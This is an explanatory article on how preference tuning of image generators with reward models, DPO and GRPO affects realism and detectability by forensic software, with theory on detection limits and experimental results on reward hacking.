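# Does training media generators on human approval make their fakes undetectable?

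## How media generators are trained on human approval and how fakes are detected

Media generators are machine-learning models that produce images, video, speech or text, usually from a written request called a prompt. Developers commonly train them first on a very large collection of examples, then tune them in a shorter second stage using people's judgements of their output.

To train a portrait generator on human approval, a company can show raters pairs of generated portraits and ask which in each pair is more convincing. It collects many of these choices and trains the generator to make more of what the raters picked. This plausibly makes it harder for a picture editor to tell the generator's portraits from photographs, because raters who reject waxy skin and six-fingered hands are rejecting flaws that give a fake away. Detection software, however, can measure statistical traces that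 no rater ever saw. Companies also often ask raters which picture they like, which may not be the one that looks most real.

### From noise to a picture

The dominant image generators are diffusion models and the closely related flow models. To train either kind, developers deliberately corrupt real data, and a neural network learns to undo the corruption (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*).

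In a flow model the corruption follows a straight line. Write $x_0$ for a real picture, $x_1$ for pure random noise and $t$ for the position between them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network receives the noisy mixture $x_t$, the value of $t$ and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which is the direction from picture to noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and subtracts a little of the predicted velocity at each step until $t$ reaches 0. It needs many steps because a very noisy mixture could have come from a huge number of pictures, and each step can only move towards their average. The layout settles before the fine detail.

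Many generators perform these steps on a compressed version of the image, which takes less computation than working on pixels. A separate network, the decoder, then expands the result to full size.

The base model is the generator before tuning. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) contrast the two stages of training in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*. In the first stage, the dataset defines the correct output, so training constantly pulls the generator's output back towards the data. In the second stage, the reward guides training instead, and any property of the output that the reward does not measure can drift.

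### From choices to a score

A tuning run can easily produce hundreds of thousands of images, far more than people can judge as it goes. Developers therefore usually train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a number. They fit it so that the numbers predict people's choices, and the standard link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,A) - r(c,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

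Here $c$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give each image a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. These chances depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$ over the recorded choices. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that each choice shifts the gap in the winner's favour by an amount proportional to the prediction error. The scores therefore change a lot when the model gave the winner a low chance, but barely change when it predicted the result with near certainty.

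In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model to about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. The votes came from users of Arena, a public site for blind comparisons of AI models. The team then used the reward model, alongside automated checks on whether images followed their prompts, to tune two strong image generators, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4. While fitting the reward model, they randomly shifted the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise to individual pixels, to make the scores less sensitive to low-level image statistics. Much forensic software depends on such statistics, which a reward model trained this way probably detects poorly.

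The score's meaning depends on the question raters answered. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, collect the instructions behind three widely used datasets. The instruction for Pick-a-Pic was "Click the image you personally prefer." Raters for HPD were asked to rank four images, considering "personal aesthetic appeal", match to the prompt and image quality. Raters for ImageRewardDB were asked to rank images by match to the prompt, high fidelity and harmlessness. High fidelity comes closest to realism, but raters for these datasets were not asked which image could pass for a photograph.

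Developers can learn a preference reward from answers like these. They can also build a realism reward, for instance by asking people which picture looks more like a real photograph. A detector reward uses no human answers and rises as a forensic detector becomes less confident that the image is generated.

### Training on the choices: DPO and GRPO

The usual goal of tuning is a compromise between a high reward and closeness to the base model:

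$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In this formula $\pi(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the tuned generator produces image $x$ for prompt $c$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the base model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The whole subtracted term is the KL penalty. Lai and colleagues give the exact solution:

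$$\pi^*(x \mid c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}$$

So perfect tuning would only change the relative odds of images that the base model could already make. If one image scores one point higher than another, tuning multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this solution to do without a reward model. Turn the equation around and the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both images in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels inside the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves a loss on the generator itself. With $x_w$ for the winner and $x_l$ for the loser:

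$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(x_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w \mid c)} - \log\frac{\pi(x_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

Relative to the base model, the generator should raise the winner's probability more than the loser's. Diffusion models would need a lot of computation to find the probability of a finished image, so the image version of DPO instead adds the same noise to the winner and the loser and measures how accurately the network predicts that noise in each. Training then pushes the network to predict the noise more accurately than the base model on winners and less accurately on losers.

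Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the reward model and learns from fresh images. It began as a method for language models, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought it to flow models. For one prompt the generator makes a group of $G$ images. The reward model gives each a reward $R_i$, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's mean and spread:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

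If four portraits score 20, 21, 21 and 22, the mean is 21 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so their relative scores are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update makes the denoising steps behind the last portrait more likely and those behind the first less likely. A cap limits the size of each update, and most versions also use a KL penalty. A flow model's starting noise normally determines its whole path, which gives the algorithm little to explore, so Liu and colleagues add fresh noise at every step during training.

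Each image is scored relative to the others in its group, so the best of four fakes earns a positive score whether the group is poor or superb. Unless every image in the group ties, training has something to reinforce, even after the output reaches some fixed standard.

DPO usually learns from a stored set of pairs, and *Lens* (2026), a paper on training an image model efficiently, describes methods of this type as relatively simple and stable. GRPO uses new scores for whatever the generator is currently producing. Training can therefore push the generator toward high-scoring kinds of output that raters never judged, with a risk of reward hacking, meaning that the score rises without the improvement it was supposed to measure. Developers also combine the two methods. *Z-Image* (2025) describes training an image model first with DPO, on things that software can check, such as lettering and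 object counts, and then with GRPO, for photorealism, aesthetics and instruction-following.

Both methods extend beyond pictures. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025, on video, speech and 3D objects among other things. Training can also proceed without a reward model. In one trial by McAllister and colleagues, a team member spent about four hours judging 3,200 pairs of images live during training.

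### What a forensic detector responds to

A forensic detector is software that estimates whether a file was generated. *OmniAID* (2025) proposes one and divides the traces of generation into anomalies that depend on the picture's content and artefacts that do not. This roughly matches the division between flaws a person could see and traces a person could not.

Familiar visible flaws in generated images include extra fingers, shadows that fall in conflicting directions, and faces with what *RealGen* (2025) calls an oily appearance. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) asked participants to mark one or two suspicious points in each generated image and explain their choice in writing, to find out which cues people use. Some detectors learn to recognise such flaws. Tuning on human choices is most likely to reduce these flaws, because raters can see them and choose against images that have them.

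The way a generator builds an image leaves invisible traces, which *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) compares to the signature that an individual camera leaves in its photographs. One source of these traces is enlargement. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) examined GANs, the leading image generators of that time, one of which expanded a list of 100 numbers into a picture 1,024 pixels on each side. Such a network enlarges in stages, and filling in new pixels by a fixed rule at each stage can leave a faint regular pattern across the image. The eye misses this pattern, but a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into repeating patterns from coarse to fine, can show it as spikes. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) notes that similar but subtler patterns sometimes turn up in diffusion images.

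The decoder is another source of artifacts. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) isolates them by compressing a real photograph with the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and expanding it again with the decoder. The result has the same subject, layout and size as the original but differs in fine detail, texture and edges, so a detector trained on such pairs can learn little except the decoder's artifacts. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) also finds decoder artifacts in the newer generators SDXL and FLUX.1.

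DPO and GRPO adjust the network that removes noise. Neither formula includes the decoder, and a tuned generator usually sends its images through the same decoder as before. Tuning could still reduce the residue indirectly, by favouring compressed images that happen to decode more cleanly, but a preference reward does little to encourage this.

*Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out that social networks remove many invisible traces when they resize and compress uploads. Some newer detectors avoid part of this problem by starting from a large general-purpose vision model such as CLIP, whose features seem to be largely independent of low-level traces. The division between visible and invisible evidence is therefore rough, and many detectors use both.

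A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator's operator deliberately adds to each output so that matching software can recognise it later. The software checks for a pattern it already has, whereas a detector that relies on accidental flaws and traces has to learn them from examples. Finding the mark is strong evidence that an image came from a participating generator, but many generators add no mark, so an image without one may still be a fake.

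### Reading a detector's results

Most detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a file counts as fake. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random real file. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate real files as more suspicious than fakes.

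AUC can hide a drop in fakes' scores. If every fake from a new generator scores lower than earlier fakes did, but still above most photographs, AUC stays high while a detector with its old threshold misses nearly all the new fakes. AUC can also hide a high false positive rate, the share of real items that the detector flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploaded pictures are fakes, and a detector catches 90% of fakes with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 fakes and 495 real photographs, so about five in six of the pictures it flags are real. For a newspaper or a court, the catch rate at a very low false positive rate can matter more than AUC.

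A generator trained against one detector may learn to exploit only that detector's weaknesses, so the informative test uses a held-out detector, one that was not part of the training.

### Preferred, realistic, undetected

Pleasing people, looking real to them, and evading forensic software are separate properties of an image. Votes and reward models measure how much people like an image. To measure perceived realism, researchers need to ask viewers how real the image looks or test whether they can tell it from a photograph. They need a detector to measure whether it evades forensic software.

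Mannering and colleagues print a pair of generated faces that separates the first two. One is an attractive face with visible artefacts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model. The other is from GPT-Image-2, a far stronger 2026 model, which they prompted for an unattractive face with the same structure. Four widely used preference models all score the older, flawed image higher. These models imitate human voters, who might have chosen differently, but a generator would train on the models' scores.

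Conversely, *RealGen* observes that photographs people take are generally realistic but do not always score well on preference, so a study of both properties has to ask about each. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a study of written answers on discussion platforms, asked annotators which answer in each pair looked more like the work of a real user and, separately, which they would rather like or endorse. *Z-Image* makes a similar distinction in training, with a reward model that scores aesthetics apart from what the paper calls "AI-Content Detection perception".

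A fake can escape automated detection without achieving either. For example, a detector that looks for frequency patterns may miss a portrait showing a hand with six fingers after a social network has shrunk and recompressed the file, but anyone who counts the fingers will still know it is fake.

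## What theory predicts

If tuning worked perfectly and the reward depended only on what a rater can see, the tuned generator would produce far fewer visible flaws. Its invisible traces would also become rarer, but only to the extent that they tend to appear in the same images as the flaws. Both results follow from the formula for the optimum, which gives a very different answer when the reward comes from a perfect detector.

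### Perfect tuning reweights the base model

Fix a prompt and write $b(x)$ for the probability that the base model answers it with image $x$. For a tuned distribution $q$, the reward minus the KL penalty is

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, b)$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves the formula that Lai and colleagues give for the optimum. The proof needs only one fact: KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In outline, start with the candidate

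$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{b(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x b(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{b(x)} + \beta\log Z$. Put this into $J$ and the base model cancels:

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The second is at its best, zero, only when $q=\pi^*$, so the candidate is the unique optimum.

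Perfect tuning produces the same distribution as generating many images with the base model and filtering them by reward. The filter keeps every image that earns the highest reward, and keeps an image that scores $d$ points lower with probability $e^{-d/\beta}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes a related view, with the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

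### Traces that raters cannot see

Let $s(x)$ stand for everything about image $x$ that a rater can see, and suppose the reward depends on nothing else, so that $r(x)=\rho(s(x))$ for some function $\rho$. Two images that look the same then earn the same reward. Among all the images with a given appearance $s$, the exponential factor is a constant, and it cancels:

$$\pi^*(x \mid s) = \frac{b(x)\,e^{\rho(s)/\beta}}{\sum_{x':\,s(x')=s} b(x')\,e^{\rho(s)/\beta}} = b(x \mid s)$$

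Tuning changes how often each appearance comes up, but it leaves the mix of images behind each appearance exactly as it was. If a trace $T$ occurs in a fraction $b(T \mid s)$ of the base model's images with appearance $s$, its overall frequency after tuning is

$$\pi^*(T) = \sum_s \pi^*(s)\, b(T \mid s)$$

Only the weights $\pi^*(s)$ have moved.

For example, a base model might produce images with visible flaws 60% of the time and an invisible trace 90% of the time, with the trace in 95% of the flawed images and 82.5% of the unflawed ones. If $\beta=0.5$ and the reward subtracts 1 for a visible flaw, the filter keeps a flawed image with probability $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%. Out of 1,000 images, it keeps all 400 without visible flaws and about 81 of the 600 with them, so flawed images now make up about 17% of the 481 kept. The trace appears in about 77 of the flawed images kept and 330 of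 the unflawed ones, or about 85% of the total.

Suppose the reward instead subtracts 1 for the trace itself. The table gives the results for both rewards. Its last column assumes a detector that checks only for the trace and finds it by coincidence in 5% of real photographs.

| Generator | Images with visible flaws | Images with the trace | AUC of the trace detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 90% | 0.93 |
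| Tuned against visible flaws | 17% | 85% | 0.90 |
| Tuned against the trace | 48% | 55% | 0.75 |

Penalizing visible flaws more heavily does little to reduce how often the trace appears. Even if tuning removed every flaw, 82.5% of the images would still carry the trace, because that is its rate among images without visible flaws. Penalizing the trace itself more heavily could bring the rate below 82.5%.

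The trace could instead be more common in clean images than in flawed ones. If it occurred in 85% of the flawed images and 97.5% of the clean ones, its overall rate would still start at 90%, but tuning against visible flaws would raise it to about 95%. This might happen if the process that gives a generator clean skin and sharp edges also leaves the strongest trace. The algebra does not determine which case holds for a given generator and trace.

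The rate of visible flaws need not end up matching that of real photographs either. Some real photographs, say 5%, contain something a rater would take for a flaw, such as a hand distorted by motion blur. Doubling the penalty to 2 would cut the rate in generated images to about 2.7%, lower than in real photographs. The reward keeps pushing the rate down past the real one because it measures how good an image looks, not how often real photographs look that good.

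### A perfect discriminator as the reward

Now let the reward be the log of how much more likely an image is as a real photograph than as an output of the base model:

$$r(x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{b(x)}$$

This is the best possible detector's score with the sign reversed. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains why: with both distributions known, the ideal rule compares the two probabilities of the item at hand and picks the likelier source. Put this reward into the optimum with $\beta=1$:

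$$\pi^*(x) \;\propto\; b(x)\cdot\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{b(x)} = p_{\text{real}}(x)$$

The tuned generator now produces each possible image exactly as often as it occurs among real photographs. Visible flaws and invisible traces both become only as common as they are in real photographs, and every detector has an AUC of 0.5.

The result depends on $\beta$, since the optimum is in general proportional to $b(x)^{1-1/\beta}\,p_{\text{real}}(x)^{1/\beta}$. Considering only the trace, which appears in 90% of the base model's outputs and 5% of photographs, tuning with $\beta=2$ reduces its frequency to about 41%. With $\beta=1$ the frequency falls to 5%, the same as in photographs. With $\beta=0.5$ it falls to about 0.03%, so the trace's absence becomes a faint clue that an image is fake.

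Generative adversarial networks (GANs) pursue the same goal with a moving target. Their developers train two networks against each other: a discriminator that estimates whether an image is real, and a generator that tries to raise the estimate for its own images. Write $g(x)$ for the current generator's distribution. A perfect discriminator that sees equal numbers of real and generated images outputs

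$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+g(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{g(x)}$$

So the discriminator's log-odds are the same reward as before, with the current generator in place of the base model. Because the discriminator keeps learning, this reward shrinks to zero as the generator approaches the real distribution, and the overshoot disappears. At the ideal end point, $D(x)=\tfrac12$ for every image.

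Actual GANs never reached the theoretical optimum, where generated images are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Their images contained regular frequency patterns that a perfect discriminator would have penalized, but a finite discriminator penalizes only the differences it has learned to detect.

Tuned diffusion models are also limited by their base model, because even perfect tuning only changes how likely they are to produce each image that the base model can already make. Tuning usually leaves the decoder unchanged, and the decoder alters fine detail even when it reconstructs a real photograph. This suggests that there are many photographs it cannot produce exactly. If so, no reward can make a generator with that decoder match the distribution of real photographs.

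A developer also has no perfect discriminator and would have to use an existing forensic detector instead. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) notes that an adversary might tune a model against a known detection score. How well this works against detectors not used in training is an empirical question.

### How close is too close to detect?

Between the base model and a perfect imitation there is a range, and total variation distance (TV) measures where in that range a generator falls:

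$$\mathrm{TV}(g, p_{\text{real}}) = \frac12\sum_x \big|g(x)-p_{\text{real}}(x)\big|$$

The total variation distance between two distributions of images is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of images. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no image in common.

A detector at a given threshold picks out such a set, namely the images it flags. Its catch rate can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, add up this limit over all false positive rates $u$ from 0 to 1, remembering that no catch rate can exceed 1:

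$$\mathrm{AUC} \;\le\; \int_0^1 \min(u+\mathrm{TV},\,1)\,du \;=\; \frac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated media is 0.2, no detector can exceed an AUC of 0.68. At a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.875. Detecting fakes with few false positives is harder still, since catching 90% of fakes while flagging 1% of real items requires a TV of at least 0.89.

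Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about text, but their proof holds for any two distributions. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) states the matching limit for video of fixed resolution and bounded length. If real and generated clips are equally common, no detector can have an error rate below $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$, which is 40% at TV = 0.2 and 25% at TV = 0.5.

The AUC formula gives an upper bound, and the best detector may fall below it. Sadasivan and colleagues construct a case where it reaches the bound exactly. For an arbitrary pair of distributions, the ideal detector's catch rate is guaranteed to exceed its false positive rate by the full TV at only one threshold, which ensures an AUC of at least $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\mathrm{TV}}{2}$. At TV = 0.2, the best detector therefore has an AUC between 0.60 and 0.68.

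Tuning threatens detection only if it lowers TV. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better language models come closer to human text. In their tests on an artificial language, where they could calculate TV exactly, larger networks had a smaller TV from the true distribution. Their rough estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, also fell with size. But developers train base models like these to imitate data. Tuning on human approval instead rewards output that people like, which could move the output away from the real distribution as easily as towards it.

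Suppose that a reward based on appearance made the generator's appearances match those of photographs perfectly. TV would then equal the distance between fakes and photographs that look alike, averaged over appearances. Tuning doesn't change the distribution of fakes that share a given appearance. In the worked example, 82.5% of images from a generator with no visible flaws would still carry the trace, against 5% of photographs, so TV would be at least 0.775.

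The KL penalty also limits how much tuning can improve the fakes. By Pinsker's inequality, which *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) applies to text detection, the TV between two distributions is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. A tuned generator with a KL divergence of 0.02 from its base model can therefore be at most 0.1 closer to real photographs in TV. But the bound is useless once the divergence reaches 2, because TV can never exceed 1 anyway, and tuning could easily go that far on images with millions of pixel values.

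Nobody can compute TV for real photographs, but a detector's accuracy gives a lower bound on it. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that if a classifier has accuracy $a$ on a balanced test, TV is at least $2a-1$. A detector that is right 90% of the time shows that TV is at least 0.8. One that is right 55% of the time shows only that TV is at least 0.1, and TV could be higher because the detector may be poor. So when a tuned generator defeats a particular detector, its output may still contain traces that a better detector could find.

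### Many images from one source

All these limits apply to a single item. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator often has many, such as all the posts from one account. Let $\delta$ be the TV for one item. Then some set of items is more likely by $\delta$ under the generator than under the real source. Given $n$ independent items, the investigator counts how many fall in that set and compares the count with a threshold halfway between the two expected values. The chance of a misleading count shrinks exponentially, which gives

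$$\mathrm{TV}_n \;\ge\; 1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

The number of items needed grows as $1/\delta^2$. Combined with the guaranteed minimum AUC above, the inequality implies an AUC of at least 0.95 with 24 items when $\delta=0.5$, 150 when $\delta=0.2$ and 600 when $\delta=0.1$. Fewer may be enough in practice. In one of the team's experiments, the AUC of a simple word-count classifier rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source.

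The generator tuned directly against the trace, for example, leaves it in 55% of its images, so one image is not enough to identify a fake reliably. In a set of ten independent images from that generator, at least three will show the trace about 97% of the time, compared with about 1% of the time for a set of ten photographs.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that several independent samples may not be available. Sentences in a document depend on one another, and a teacher can't reasonably ask a student for several more essays to test one. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, but this version requires more samples, and neither version helps a picture editor who has only one anonymous photograph.

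Schnell seems right that the two papers do not contradict each other, since one is about distributions moving closer together and the other is about how much evidence the remaining separation can provide. The reply shows that detection can still work for accounts, archives and campaigns, as long as some separation remains and the items come from one source. It does not change the limit for single images.

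Garland raises a problem for both papers, which assume one known distribution of human work. Students write in different ways, and some write much like a language model. If a fraction $w$ of people produce work within a TV of $\delta$ from the generator's, a detector that catches a share $c$ of fakes must wrongly flag at least $w(c-\delta)$ of all human work. With $w=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $c=0.8$, that is 7.5%. The same argument applies to photographs if, say, a tenth of them come from phones whose heavy processing makes their photos statistically close to generated images.

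### Where the idealisation breaks

The result on invisible traces assumes that the reward depends only on appearance. Human raters' choices nearly meet this condition, but a reward model takes the pixels as input, including patterns that no rater noticed. In the worked example, the trace is more common in flawed images, so a reward model fitted to human choices could learn to use it as a cue for flaws. If the model subtracts 1 for a visible flaw and 0.2 for the trace, tuning cuts the share of images with the trace to about 79%, below the floor of 82.5%. If it instead adds 0.2 for the trace, perhaps because a faint high-frequency pattern makes images seem crisp, the share ends up at about 89%. Lai and colleagues warn that a small $\beta$ makes reward hacking more likely.

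Training also stops short of the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that GRPO and similar algorithms maximise approximations of the objective with the KL penalty. In Lai and colleagues' derivation, DPO for diffusion models replaces a loss over whole denoising paths with an upper bound computed one noise level at a time. A generator also starts from the same random noise before and after tuning, so it can't reweight its starting points as the exact solution over whole paths would require. Each of these approximations can change the mix of images behind a given appearance, which the exact optimum would preserve.

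Finally, tuning can add new traces. In practice, it does more than reweight existing images, because it adjusts millions or billions of shared weights. A change that improves faces can also alter the texture of walls and sky, and if raters don't see the alteration, their choices won't correct it. Some preference-tuned image models develop new high-frequency artefacts. These could make a generator easier to detect than its base model, or they could confuse a detector that learned the base model's traces.

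## Training on human preference: effects on realism

Training a strong image generator on general human preference does not reliably make its pictures look more real to people, and may make them look less real. In theory, a reward based on appearance removes visible flaws, but only if flawed images score lower. Many popular reward models barely penalise flaws, and several reward smooth surfaces or strong colour.

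### One generator, one reward model, five training methods

The clearest evidence comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Tencent. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, they trained FLUX.1-dev, a leading open generator at the time, in several ways. Each method used the same reward model, HPSv2.1, which predicts people's general preferences.

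Three of the training methods, ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO, already existed. ReFL and DRaFT-LV calculate which small changes to an image would raise its score and adjust the generator to make them. They train only the last denoising steps, because the calculation becomes unstable or inaccurate when it starts earlier. DanceGRPO applies GRPO to image generators. The team added Direct-Align, which can also train the early steps. It adds known noise to an image, uses the generator to remove a small part of it and subtracts the rest exactly. Their main method, SRPO (semantic relative preference optimisation), combines Direct-Align with a different way of using the reward model.

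Ten annotators trained by three experts then graded images for 500 prompts, split equally among four categories, including photographs. Five annotators graded the images for each prompt as excellent, good, pass or fail on several qualities, including realism and aesthetics. The table gives the share of top grades, with the automatic HPSv2.1 score for comparison.

| Training | Excellent for realism | Excellent for aesthetics | Excellent overall | HPSv2.1 score |
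|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 0.289 |
| ReFL | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% | 0.298 |
| DRaFT-LV | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 0.296 |
| DanceGRPO | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.297 |
| Direct-Align | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 0.294 |
| SRPO | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 0.289 |

The four methods that optimized the plain HPSv2.1 score all raised it, but none meaningfully improved realism. They didn't improve the aesthetics grades either, so this was reward hacking even if the goal was general appeal rather than realism. SRPO left the score unchanged. A developer who picked the version with the highest HPSv2.1 score would have chosen ReFL, which had the lowest aesthetics and overall grades in the table.

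The apparent harm to realism is less certain than the lack of benefit. Under the cautious assumption that each prompt counts as one independent observation, the drop from 8.2% to 5.3% after DanceGRPO is a little under two standard errors, while SRPO's gain is about twelve standard errors.

The grades are also a limited measure of perceived realism. Annotators graded generated images on a scale and did not try to tell them from photographs, and three quarters of the prompts came from categories other than photographs. SRPO's developers ran the evaluation themselves.

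### How SRPO gets realism out of a preference model

HPSv2.1 has one network that turns the image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for the prompt. The score is, up to scaling, the dot product of the two lists:

$$r(x,p) = f_{\text{img}}(x)^{\top} f_{\text{txt}}(p)$$

Changing the words therefore changes what the score measures. SRPO scores each image twice, once with a desired quality such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted quality added. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the number lists for the two versions of the prompt, the reward is the difference:

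$$r_{\text{SRPO}}(x) = f_{\text{img}}(x)^{\top}\,(C_1 - C_2)$$

Suppose a red tint adds 0.03 to an image's score under both wordings. The subtraction cancels this effect, so the reward does not favor redder images. If natural skin texture adds 0.02 under the realistic wording and subtracts 0.01 under the other, it raises the reward by 0.03. The subtraction removes a bias only to the extent that the bias is equally strong under both wordings.

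Direct-Align with the plain score earned top realism grades for 5.9% of images, compared with 38.9% for SRPO, so most of the gain must come from the change in the reward. Shen and colleagues used no new human judgements to make that change. HPSv2.1 already contained information about what looks realistic, but the plain score mixed it with everything else people like. SRPO therefore rewards realism specifically, even though its reward model learned from general preferences.

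The method works only for words that the reward model understands. The word "cyberpunk" is rare in the reward model's training data, and when the team used the method to train that style, the images developed grid-like artefacts. The contrast between wordings is also an imperfect measure of realism. Shen and colleagues computed an automatic realism score from the wordings "Realistic photo" and "CG Render". The score rose from 0.463 to 0.505 after SRPO and fell to 0.414 after DanceGRPO, but it also rose slightly after ReFL, although the annotators' realism grades fell.

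The effect on realism also depends on which denoising steps are trained. In a separate test with the reward model PickScore, the team trained on the noisiest quarter of the steps, the least noisy quarter, or all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators marked which of the three images looked most over-processed or lacking in detail. They picked the image from the model trained only on the least noisy quarter much more often. Those late steps settle texture and colour, where a generator can easily raise its reward score by smoothing the picture.

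### Why general preference drifts from realism

Some reward models are biased towards particular visual styles. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. They also cite earlier findings that such models favour smooth images with little detail. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) finds that existing reward models tend to give lower scores to features of high-quality images.

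The content of images can also drift. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that began adding people to scenes when the prompt didn't mention any. It also drifted towards anime and illustration unless the prompt asked for a photograph. A separate preference score rose with the reward early in training, but later stalled or fell.

Reward models are also bad at detecting malformed objects and bodies. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images, one with visible artefacts and one without. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, while a popular aesthetic scorer did so in 42% and ImageReward in 68%. In *PortraitGen*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) show that several standard reward models score one generated portrait with badly distorted hands above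 the real photograph it imitates.

People do care about such flaws. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, had more than 40 raters compare pairs of images on six specific qualities and overall. The overall ratings correlated strongly with aesthetics, but also with anatomy and freedom from artefacts. PickScore, the best reward model they tested, correlated with the overall ratings at only about 0.5. So some of the drift from realism probably comes from reward models learning only part of what people want.

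Another part arises because people want different things. Shen and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of 65.7% on the ImageReward test set and 59.7% on HPDv2, the dataset on which they trained their generator. Two raters choosing at random between two images would agree 50% of the time. If every rater sides with the majority with the same probability $p$, two raters agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so these figures imply that a rater sides with the majority about 78% and 72% of the time. A single score fitted to all the raters can't match each person's taste, but it can capture a mild shared liking for brightness or smoothness. A generator that trains on the score for thousands of steps can turn that mild liking into a consistent style across its images.

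Many people know this style as the "AI look". It has shiny surfaces, waxy skin, bright light and heavily blurred backgrounds. Krea, which makes image-generation tools, published an account of it in 2025 that *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes. Krea gives the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawing. A generator could learn either taste well, but training on both at once produces a compromise that pleases neither user.

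Krea traces some of the AI look to the choice of training images, which comes before preference tuning. Many developers choose these images with LAION Aesthetics, an automatic scorer that Krea found to be biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. FLUX.1-dev may have had some preference tuning before its release, in which case the Tencent experiment measured the effect of adding more.

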